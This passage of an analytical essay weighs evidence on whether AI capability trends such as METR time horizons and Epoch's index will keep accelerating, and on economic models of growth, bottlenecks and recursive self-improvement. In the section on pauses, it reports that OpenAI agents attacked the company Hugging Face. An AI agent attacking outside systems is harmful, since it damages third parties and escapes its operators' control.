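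Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as novelty, scarce resources and changing conditions. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the original tasks. The 70-day figure is probably too short, because the people who labelled the problems underestimated how long the easiest ones take. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and again found exponential trends, although the horizons varied widely.

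These replications support the growth rate of AI's horizon much more than its current length. If the horizon on messy work were 30 times shorter but doubled just as fast, messy work would lag by about five doublings, which is 14 months at the fast rate and less than three years at the slow one. A sceptic who concludes that messy work will stay out of reach for long needs evidence that AI is improving at it more slowly.

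In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work, and finds much shorter time horizons than METR's. At OpenAI, the horizon for 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend implied. This is a short period, and employees may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. Even so, this is the right kind of evidence, because it measures growth on real work.

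A single low score is weaker evidence than a trend. In November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long, realistic tasks from 11 fields. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that the best model completed 12% of the tasks and that no model completed any of the legal ones. SemiAnalysis blamed safety filters for some of the low scores. Models could be improving at these tasks quickly or slowly, and we won't know which until SemiAnalysis repeats the test.

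Witkin also objects that METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI results fitted the contractors' times better. METR therefore advises readers to interpret a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. If experienced staff were faster by the same factor on short and long tasks, using their times would lower every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

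### Half the time

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but think the graph's premise is flawed. They object to the 50% standard and to using human time as a measure of difficulty.

Few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the time horizons four to six times shorter but barely changes their doubling time, which falls from 207 days to 204. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, considers a simple model of this gap, in which an AI has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, measured in human time. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the task's length. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the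 99% horizon is about a seventieth, so an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than this model predicts, so AI may be even less reliable than that. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

An employer may also care which tasks a model fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the model reliably completes could use it for those, even if its time horizon were modest.

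### Does human time measure difficulty?

Marcus also objects that tasks that take people longer aren't necessarily harder for AI. He mentions the trouble language models have had finding the letter *r* in "strawberry". On METR's software tasks, AI success falls fairly steadily as human time rises, which partly answers this objection. But when METR tried tasks that involve understanding video, human time was a poor guide to AI success.

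Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than the standard method did.

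They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. They also calculated a general ability score for each model, not expressed in minutes. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, so METR's straight line may track ability at software tasks well even where the lengths in minutes are misleading. But nobody knows how AI difficulty relates to human time beyond about 30 hours, where METR's older tasks end. If difficulty barely rises there, a small improvement in ability could lengthen horizons sharply. If it rises steeply, horizons could stall while models keep getting better.

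### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI also calculates ability scores from many existing benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. No single benchmark covers the whole period, but Epoch can place all the models on one scale because many of them have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian note that the resulting scores are harder to interpret. Epoch gives GPT-4 a score of about 126 and GPT-5 a score of 150, but the 24-point difference doesn't correspond to any amount of work.

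They correspond to the odds of answering a question correctly. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, a model's odds on a hard question triple every year, and each tripling raises its index by ten points.

| Year | Index | Odds of a correct answer | Chance of a correct answer | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 to 9 | 10% | – |
| 1 | 110 | 3 to 9 | 25% | 15 |
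| 2 | 120 | 9 to 9 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 130 | 27 to 9 | 75% | 25 |
| 4 | 140 | 81 to 9 | 90% | 15 |
| 5 | 150 | 243 to 9 | 96% | 6 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In terms of the table, this is as if the odds had tripled each year before that date and grown eightfold each year after it. The 90% figure doesn't depend on where Epoch puts the zero or how large it makes a point, because neither choice changes the ratio of the two rates.

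The shape of the trend depends on the decision to count equal multiples of the odds of success as equal steps. The same history looks linear as an ability score and exponential as a time horizon, and neither shape is more correct. A steeper line means that models began to pass harder tests sooner, but not that they became useful 90% faster, or that going from 140 to 150 matters as much outside the tests as going from 130 to 140. The speed-up in Epoch's scores roughly coincides with METR's faster trend since 2024, which is some confirmation. But both measures use many of the same models and mostly tasks with checkable answers, so they could share a bias.

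Anthropic's own version of the index shows a second acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks at the company in 2026 and reported in November that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. It also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

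The evidence for a lasting change of pace comes largely from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. He may well be right, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

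### Benchmarks with a ceiling

When METR's tasks become too easy for a model, its estimated time horizon can be far too high. By contrast, a test scored out of 100 understates progress, which seems to stop as scores approach the maximum. The model in the table above improves at a constant rate, but its yearly gain in score falls from 25 points to 6.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, mistakes this effect for a slowdown. He argues that the evidence from 2023–2025 refutes the idea of an intelligence explosion, partly because he sees diminishing returns on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Yearly gains on it fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending on AI research grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion.

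OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. Later models could add at most 13.6 points, so a gain as large as 2021's was no longer possible. Gains that look small in points can still eliminate a large share of the remaining errors. An improvement from 44% to 60.1% adds 16.1 points and eliminates 29% of errors, while one from 90% to 93.6% adds only 3.6 points but eliminates 36%. The longest time horizon in METR's series also rose from one hour to more than four between February and November 2025, the year with the smallest MMLU gain.

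El Louadi also presents a graph of smooth improvement since 2012, with no bend where AI might have begun to speed up its own development. He calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula that links computing power to performance, not from test results, so it would have been smooth however the models had performed.

His point about spending doesn't depend on MMLU or the graph. Companies have used rapidly growing amounts of money and computing power to achieve the recent gains, much as chipmakers kept Moore's law going with ever more researchers.

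## Whether the AI trend is flattening

When asked to show that AI progress is slowing, few sceptics have responded with a fitted curve. Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, did so in a February 2026 preprint, which argues that METR's time horizons support a levelling-off about as well as continued exponential growth. New models exceeded the upper limit of their main curve within weeks, but the preprint's argument about what exponential progress depends on is more lasting.

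### An S-curve that bends in June 2025

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's estimates for 15 models that were among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit put the curve's inflection point at 6 June 2025. They say METR had tried the same kind of curve, found an inflection point far in the future, and dismissed an early plateau for that reason.

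A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point, when the curve was already past halfway. The curve also passes close to GPT-5's measured horizon, so it implies that no later model could have a horizon much more than twice as long. On the tasks METR used at the time, the ceiling would be at most four and a half hours.

Their second model multiplies two components, each with its own S-curve. "Base" ability comes from a model's size and training data. "Reasoning" is working through a problem step by step before answering, which OpenAI's o1-preview introduced as a trained skill in September 2024. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. The combined forecast hardly differs from METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

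Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. But they also claim in the abstract that the data don't support exponential growth even over short periods, and they describe progress in the conclusion as plateauing or possibly linear. It is therefore somewhat understandable if readers took the paper for a forecast.

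### Errors in minutes or in multiples

METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizon itself, which gives the newest models nearly all the weight. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds. A curve that put it at two minutes would be wrong by a factor of 60, but with horizons measured in minutes, the squared error would be less than 4. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, and a curve that was 10% too low there would have a squared error of about 188. The GPT-5 error would therefore count nearly 50 times as much as the GPT-2 error, whereas in a fit to the logarithm the GPT-2 error would count about 1,500 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

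An S-curve chosen this way can fit the last few models closely and get the earlier ones badly wrong. For example, if it passes near Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 and reaches half its ceiling, at 100 minutes or more, that June, it puts GPT-4's horizon in March 2023 at less than half a minute. METR's estimate is about four minutes. METR's uncertainty grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, which a logarithmic scale allows for. Raw minutes would be a reasonable scale if the uncertainty were the same number of minutes for every model.

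The evidence is thinnest for the newest models. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks fell in that range. The bend in the S-curve therefore depends heavily on those 14 tasks. METR also objects to logistic fits in general because, with data from only the early part of the curve, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

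Ge and colleagues compared their curves by how closely each matched the horizons of the same 15 models. The errors below are the square roots of the mean squared errors they report.

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, each an S-curve | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, each a flexible curve | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, each an exponential | 54 minutes |

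The ranking is weak evidence against exponentials. A curve with more adjustable numbers usually fits old data better, and the S-curve has three while the exponential has two. The two-exponential model in the last row includes METR's single exponential as a special case, in which reasoning contributes nothing, so it should fit at least as well. It did three times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks and then scored them on horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that a real test needs new data.

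### The models that came next

METR published the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, 15 days after the date on the preprint. It was about 12 hours on METR's newer tasks, or 3.4 times GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks, while the S-curve's ceiling was roughly double GPT-5's horizon. The lower end of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is five hours, which is below the ceiling, so this result alone isn't decisive. But Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, and even the lowest of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. The ceiling could be right only if METR overestimated the horizons of all three models by more than 50%. METR has too few long tasks, so it is hard to tell how far above the ceiling these models are, but they are very probably above it.

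Some evidence against the S-curve was available before the preprint came out. METR had added Claude Opus 4.5 to its tracker seven weeks earlier, on 19 December 2025, but the model isn't among the 15. Before METR's March correction, Opus 4.5's horizon on the newer tasks was about 1.5 times GPT-5's. That increase took less than four months and was about half of all the future growth the S-curve allowed.

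In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives the preprint first place in his hall of fame for misidentified sigmoids. He is right that the next results were far above the curve. But he writes that the team predicted a plateau was likely, when they had called it only plausible. He also leaves out the two-part model, which put the break with METR's trend in the summer.

METR's original line was also too low. If GPT-5's horizon had grown at the rate of that line, doubling every 207 days, it would have been about 1.8 times as long six months later, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was far longer than that. The two-part model stayed close to METR's line over this period, so it was too low as well. The early 2026 results count against the plateau, but they can't show whether growth is exponential or faster than exponential.

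### Slow and fast growth in the same office

METR can't measure long horizons well, so a slowdown since the spring of 2026 might show up first in records of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows of the next table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting a success curve like METR's to each month's two figures.

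| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the tasks in the table. But it suggests how two people could read the same records and disagree. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Naam, who sees slow progress in OpenAI's records, uses the 80% standard and also gets about 16 minutes, after correcting for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

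On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so its graph did not show this split. One explanation is that the agents now have a fair chance at many long tasks but still fail at some short ones for reasons that greater ability doesn't fix, such as missing context. OpenAI's agents also did better at some types of work than others, succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A sceptic can use these records to argue that *reliable* automation is advancing slowly, which is a narrower claim than that AI progress is flattening. The records cover only seven months at one company, so they are limited evidence for either claim.

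### Staggered S-curves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about technologies that improve one after another, and it doesn't depend on their failed curve. Suppose overall capability is the product of several components, each with its own S-curve, and their inflection points are evenly spaced in time. The growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' growth rates. In suitable units, each component grows at a rate of 1 long before its inflection point, ½ at that point, and almost 0 long afterwards. The overall growth rate is therefore roughly the number of components that have not yet reached their inflection points.

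With four well-spaced components, growth starts at a rate of about 4 and falls to about 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 at the four inflection points. Capability keeps rising quickly for most of this time and levels off only after the last component has passed its inflection point.

Ge and colleagues summarise this as exponential progress until the final inflection point, but they add that the rate falls along the way, and growth at a falling rate isn't exponential. On METR's logarithmic graph, a fixed set of such components would produce a line that bends downwards from the first inflection point onwards. METR's doubling times have become shorter, which this fixed set can't explain. A new component has to speed up progress, as reasoning does in the two-part model, where it contributes nothing to AI models that weren't trained for it.

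The theorem therefore implies that whether the curve flattens depends on whether researchers keep finding new methods. Exponential growth can last if they find new components about as fast as the old ones run out. If they stop, growth slows and eventually ends. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless another breakthrough arrives, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will.

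Whether the AI trend is flattening depends partly on how many separate advances drive it. If progress comes from a few large breakthroughs, such as reasoning, a single period without one could flatten the trend. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the improvement in algorithms to many small changes that add up. In that case, dozens of S-curves overlap at any time, and no single one matters much. That would make the trend smoother and an abrupt stop less likely, although small improvements can also become harder to find.

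A reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has gone from simple chatbots to web search, to reasoning and then to agents that carry out whole tasks, so the burden of proof is on sceptics to explain why the sequence would stop there. The sequence is a reason to expect another step, but it includes only the steps that worked, and we can't tell from it how long the next one will take. Other readers think the missing step is continual learning, in which a model would keep learning from experience after its release. They disagree about whether companies can add it to existing models.

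One of them finds Alexander's answer persuasive. Alexander argues that companies are content to scale up methods that already work, and would put far more effort into finding new ones if scaling stopped working. This is a good reason to doubt that a plateau would be permanent, but a weaker reason to expect no plateau at all, because a search that begins after progress stalls may take years.

### What the trend consumes

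AI progress depends on more than new methods. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, combine three sources of growth into "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. The yearly rates below are theirs.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | Physics and the cost of making chips |
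| Spending on computing hardware | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | Money, chip supply and electricity |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | 1.6 | Unknown |
| All three together | 11-fold | 3.5 | |

Computing power per dollar has the longest record, about six decades, but contributes the least. Growth in spending is closest to its limit. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, puts the four companies' investment growth at 77% in a year. That is already slower than 2.5-fold growth, although the total includes more than AI hardware. If their investment grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2030, close to the yearly output of the American economy. Believers and sceptics should therefore agree that spending can't keep growing at the rate of the past decade for much longer.

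Electricity and chips could limit AI's growth sooner than money does. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined both constraints, along with the supply of training data and the time it takes to move data between chips. It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the tightest constraint and chip production next. The largest training runs would reach roughly that size by then if they kept growing fourfold a year, as they have recently. This supports believers who expect a few more years of growth, provided that companies want to pay for it, but it gives them much less support for the 2030s.

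The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown earlier, predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+" in a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and computing power. One of his concerns is reinforcement learning, which companies could expand with little extra computation while it used only a small part of their computing power. If a method uses 1% of the computation in a training run, making it ten times larger adds 9% to the total. Once it uses half, making it ten times larger multiplies the total by 5.5. Further gains from expanding the method therefore require much more computation, even if it works as well as before.

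The rate for algorithms is the least certain of the three. Davidson's 2021 forecast used a 44-fold saving in image recognition over seven years, which works out to 1.7-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent estimate of 6-fold a year for modern AI models. With the other two rates unchanged, effective compute would grow from 6-fold to more than 22-fold a year, depending on which estimate is used.

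If spending stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, or 2.2 doublings instead of 3.5. If time horizons kept pace with effective compute, METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023 would lengthen to about 210 days, close to its average since 2019. This slowdown would refute premise 2 (that the speed-up will continue) in the strict sense, but the horizon would still more than triple every year. A sceptic who expects a plateau has to argue that algorithms will stop improving too, or that extra effective compute will stop producing extra ability.

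The first of these is possible because the three sources may not be independent. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that researchers find some of the best algorithms only by working at ever larger scales. Algorithmic progress would then slow along with spending. Davidson also thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back, although it hasn't prevented the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

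The cause of that acceleration is in dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, according to Infobae. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. If Imas and Garicano are right, Anthropic has been relying more on inputs that can't keep growing so fast.

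METR saw no important obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It said it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles changed several times during the assessment. Genewein and colleagues are similarly unsure about the longer run. They think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, but that current methods could equally reach their limits by then. A shortage of training data may not stop progress, because models can also learn from data they generate in simulations and in the real world.

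A plateau in what the best models can do would not stop the cost of using them from falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, even without growth in spending, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This matters for premise 3 (that a continued speed-up would transform the world) because much wider use of existing abilities could produce some of the effect on the world, though lower costs would not help with work that no model can do.

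### When people stop the trend

Companies or governments can also slow the trend on purpose. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It later dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). On a graph of public models, a shelved model looks the same as a failure to build a better one. Longer pauses would delay AI's arrival at any given level, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but they are not evidence about a technical ceiling, and the companies can end them at any time. Someone who expects the trend to stop because of deliberate pauses needs evidence about politics and corporate decisions,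 which a curve fitted to model scores can't provide.

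## Models of how faster technology would change the economy

AI could keep improving at its recent pace without changing economic growth much, in which case premise 3 (that a continued speed-up would transform the world) would be false. Something similar happened with computers. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". Computing power doubled nearly 27 times while the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Anyone who expects more from AI has to explain what it would do that computers didn't.

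### Output that can buy workers

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, thinks AI could restore the loop between output, population and ideas that the demographic transition broke. He imagines Google announcing robots that could do any human task for less than it costs to employ a person. Companies could then use output to build more robots, so the workforce would grow with output again, and some of the robots would do research.

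Davidson calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. If doubling every accumulable input more than doubles output, each round of investment is proportionally larger than the last, and growth accelerates. If output less than doubles, the loop fades out. A simplified model shows what this takes:

output = (all research done so far)^(1/β) × (machines and AI workers)^α × fixed inputs

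Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the model of research productivity, and α is the share of income that goes to inputs output can buy. If research effort keeps pace with output, growth accelerates when

α + 1/β > 1

Suppose β is 2, so that doubling all the research ever done improves technology by 41%. When people do the work, machines earn about a third of income, and doubling both machines and research multiplies output by 1.8, which is too little for growth to accelerate. If AI workers replace people, and only land and other natural resources stay fixed, α might be 0.9. Doubling everything else then multiplies output by 2.6, and growth accelerates. Ideas getting harder to find would prevent this only if β were above 10, meaning that each 1% improvement in technology took more than 10% more research. So the finding that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't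 refute Davidson, although it does give good reason to expect slower growth without such AI.

Davidson also found little theoretical support for steady growth. Most models produce it only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and the models he trusts most predict that growth will slow as population growth slows. A sceptic who expects 2% a year until 2100 is therefore extending a trend that economists can't easily explain, much as Bouchard accuses believers of doing.

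Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century, meaning growth of more than 30% a year, above 10%. He got this by estimating a more than 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI, and a more than one-third chance that such AI would cause explosive growth. The second number is his estimate for a strong version of premise 3, and it leaves a lot of doubt about whether growth would be explosive even if machines could do everything people do. The world economy has never grown at close to 30% a year, but Davidson replies that 3% growth was also unprecedented when the world reached it shortly after 1900. This is a good answer to the claim that 30% growth is impossible, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

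### The slowest task

The main objection to this argument is that tasks AI can't do could limit growth. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, automation raises growth, but essential tasks that are hard to improve hold it back. The tasks are complements, so having more of one doesn't make up for too little of another.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work, and AI does 90 of them instantly and at no cost. People still need 10 hours to do the rest. If everyone moves to that work, they can finish ten projects in the time that one used to take. Making the AI a thousand times faster wouldn't help, because the automated part already takes no time. Output can grow by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − the automated share), which is 2 if half the work is automated and 100 if 99% is.

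This calculation assumes that tasks can't substitute for each other at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general limit:

largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − automated share)^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 0, automating 90% gives at most a tenfold speed-up. If σ is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold, and as σ approaches 1 the limit disappears.

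Even a tenfold increase would be enormous. Growth of 2% a year takes about 116 years to produce one, and American income per person has grown roughly tenfold since 1900. If AI achieved this in 20 years, the economy would grow by about 12% a year, faster than China's did during its long boom. That is well below Davidson's threshold for explosive growth but would plausibly match the industrial revolution. Bottlenecks are therefore a much better argument against unlimited growth than against transformation. Erdil and Besiroglu argue similarly in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that output could rise massively for a time even if regulation, or a preference for goods made by people, kept large parts of the economy unautomated. They consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything.

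The objection is stronger if automation is partial and slow. Automating half of all tasks over 30 years would add at most about 2.3 percentage points to yearly growth, and perhaps much less, because the machines would cost money.

### Weak links in the historical record

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Most of the benefit of automating a task therefore comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, their total factor productivity would have grown 87% less by 2023.

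This helps to explain why a century of automation didn't make growth explode. The tasks left to people improved slowly, and they limited what all the fast-improving machines could add. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". They simulated two futures in which automation produces ideas, and those ideas lead to more automation:

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075.
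- If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060.

Growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth can't accelerate much until machines have replaced the vast majority of these links. Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers of AI arrive sooner even while they delay its benefits, because breaking one link can do great damage. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system long before AI could run it.

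The numbers are less reliable than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their results may change, as they already have. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites an earlier version in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

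In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. Historical data can't settle this, because AI might change the rate of automation that Jones and Tonetti took from that data. Even 13% annual growth would double the economy in less than six years, so in that scenario Jones and the blogger disagree about the size of a transformation.

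A bottleneck can also shrink. If people are needed for 10% of tasks this year, 5% next year and 2.5% the year after, the limit on output doubles every year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Much then depends on how quickly the unautomated share is falling, and AI research is one of the few fields where anyone has tried to estimate that rate.

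### AI that speeds up AI research

Most AI research happens on computers, so it involves few of the physical tasks that could hold back the wider economy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that automating research would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI workers that companies can run has been growing about 25-fold a year, because the supply of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold and models of a given ability become ten times cheaper to run. While AI does little research, its growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI does as much as people do, the total would grow about 13-fold in the next year at these rates.

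This argument can hold even if ideas get harder to find. If β is 2, fitting a century of 2% growth into ten years would take ten times as much research effort at the start and about 550 times as much by the end. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it could provide the whole increase in about two years. The argument is less secure in assuming that AI workers can replace researchers and that experiments can keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

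Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. They follow an improvement around a loop:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Both have roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency.
2. More efficient algorithms make models more capable. A 1% gain adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
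3. More capable models add to research effort, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

The acceleration sustains itself if a 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1%. This requires each additional index point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, so a 1% gain leads to a further gain of only about 0.6%. They conclude that this feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain the acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

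A loop of this strength could still speed up AI development considerably. If each gain produces another 0.6 times as large, and so on, the total is about 2.5 times the original gain. Continued progress would still depend on adding more people and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. So neither a fast trend nor the absence of a speed-up shows whether the loop has reached the threshold for self-amplification.

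The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. If algorithms are improving tenfold a year, the highest figure Cunningham and colleagues list, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. If research effort is growing faster than threefold, the requirement rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that effort may be growing faster.

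### Why both kinds of progress matter

Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, divides AI progress into capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (how much work it does per unit of computing power). If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back research, as in the tenfold example. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

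To estimate capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and task lengths. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work left to people. He calculated that each time cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2.1, barely above the factor of 2 needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. The same doubling raises the limit that human tasks place on research 11-fold, which is more than enough.

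These central estimates narrowly favour an acceleration, but all are uncertain. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, efficiency was the only obstacle. He says the 49% is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. The acceleration sustained itself in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency progress, but in none of those in the bottom fifth.

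The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be one of the largest bottlenecks. It also assumes that METR's tasks have roughly the same mix of lengths as real AI research, but METR chose mostly tasks whose answers a program can check. The omission and the assumption probably both make an acceleration look more likely. On the other hand, the model makes little allowance for AI that is better than any human at choosing what to investigate.

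Tadepalli and Cunningham's team nearly agree about efficiency but reach different conclusions, mainly because Cunningham's team estimate how much AI helps research now, whereas Tadepalli asks where current trends would lead as AI takes over more of the work. The loop could be too weak today but strong enough in a few years.

### How long an acceleration could last

Thorstad doubts that very fast growth can be sustained, because good ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks appear, and energy and materials run short. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess.

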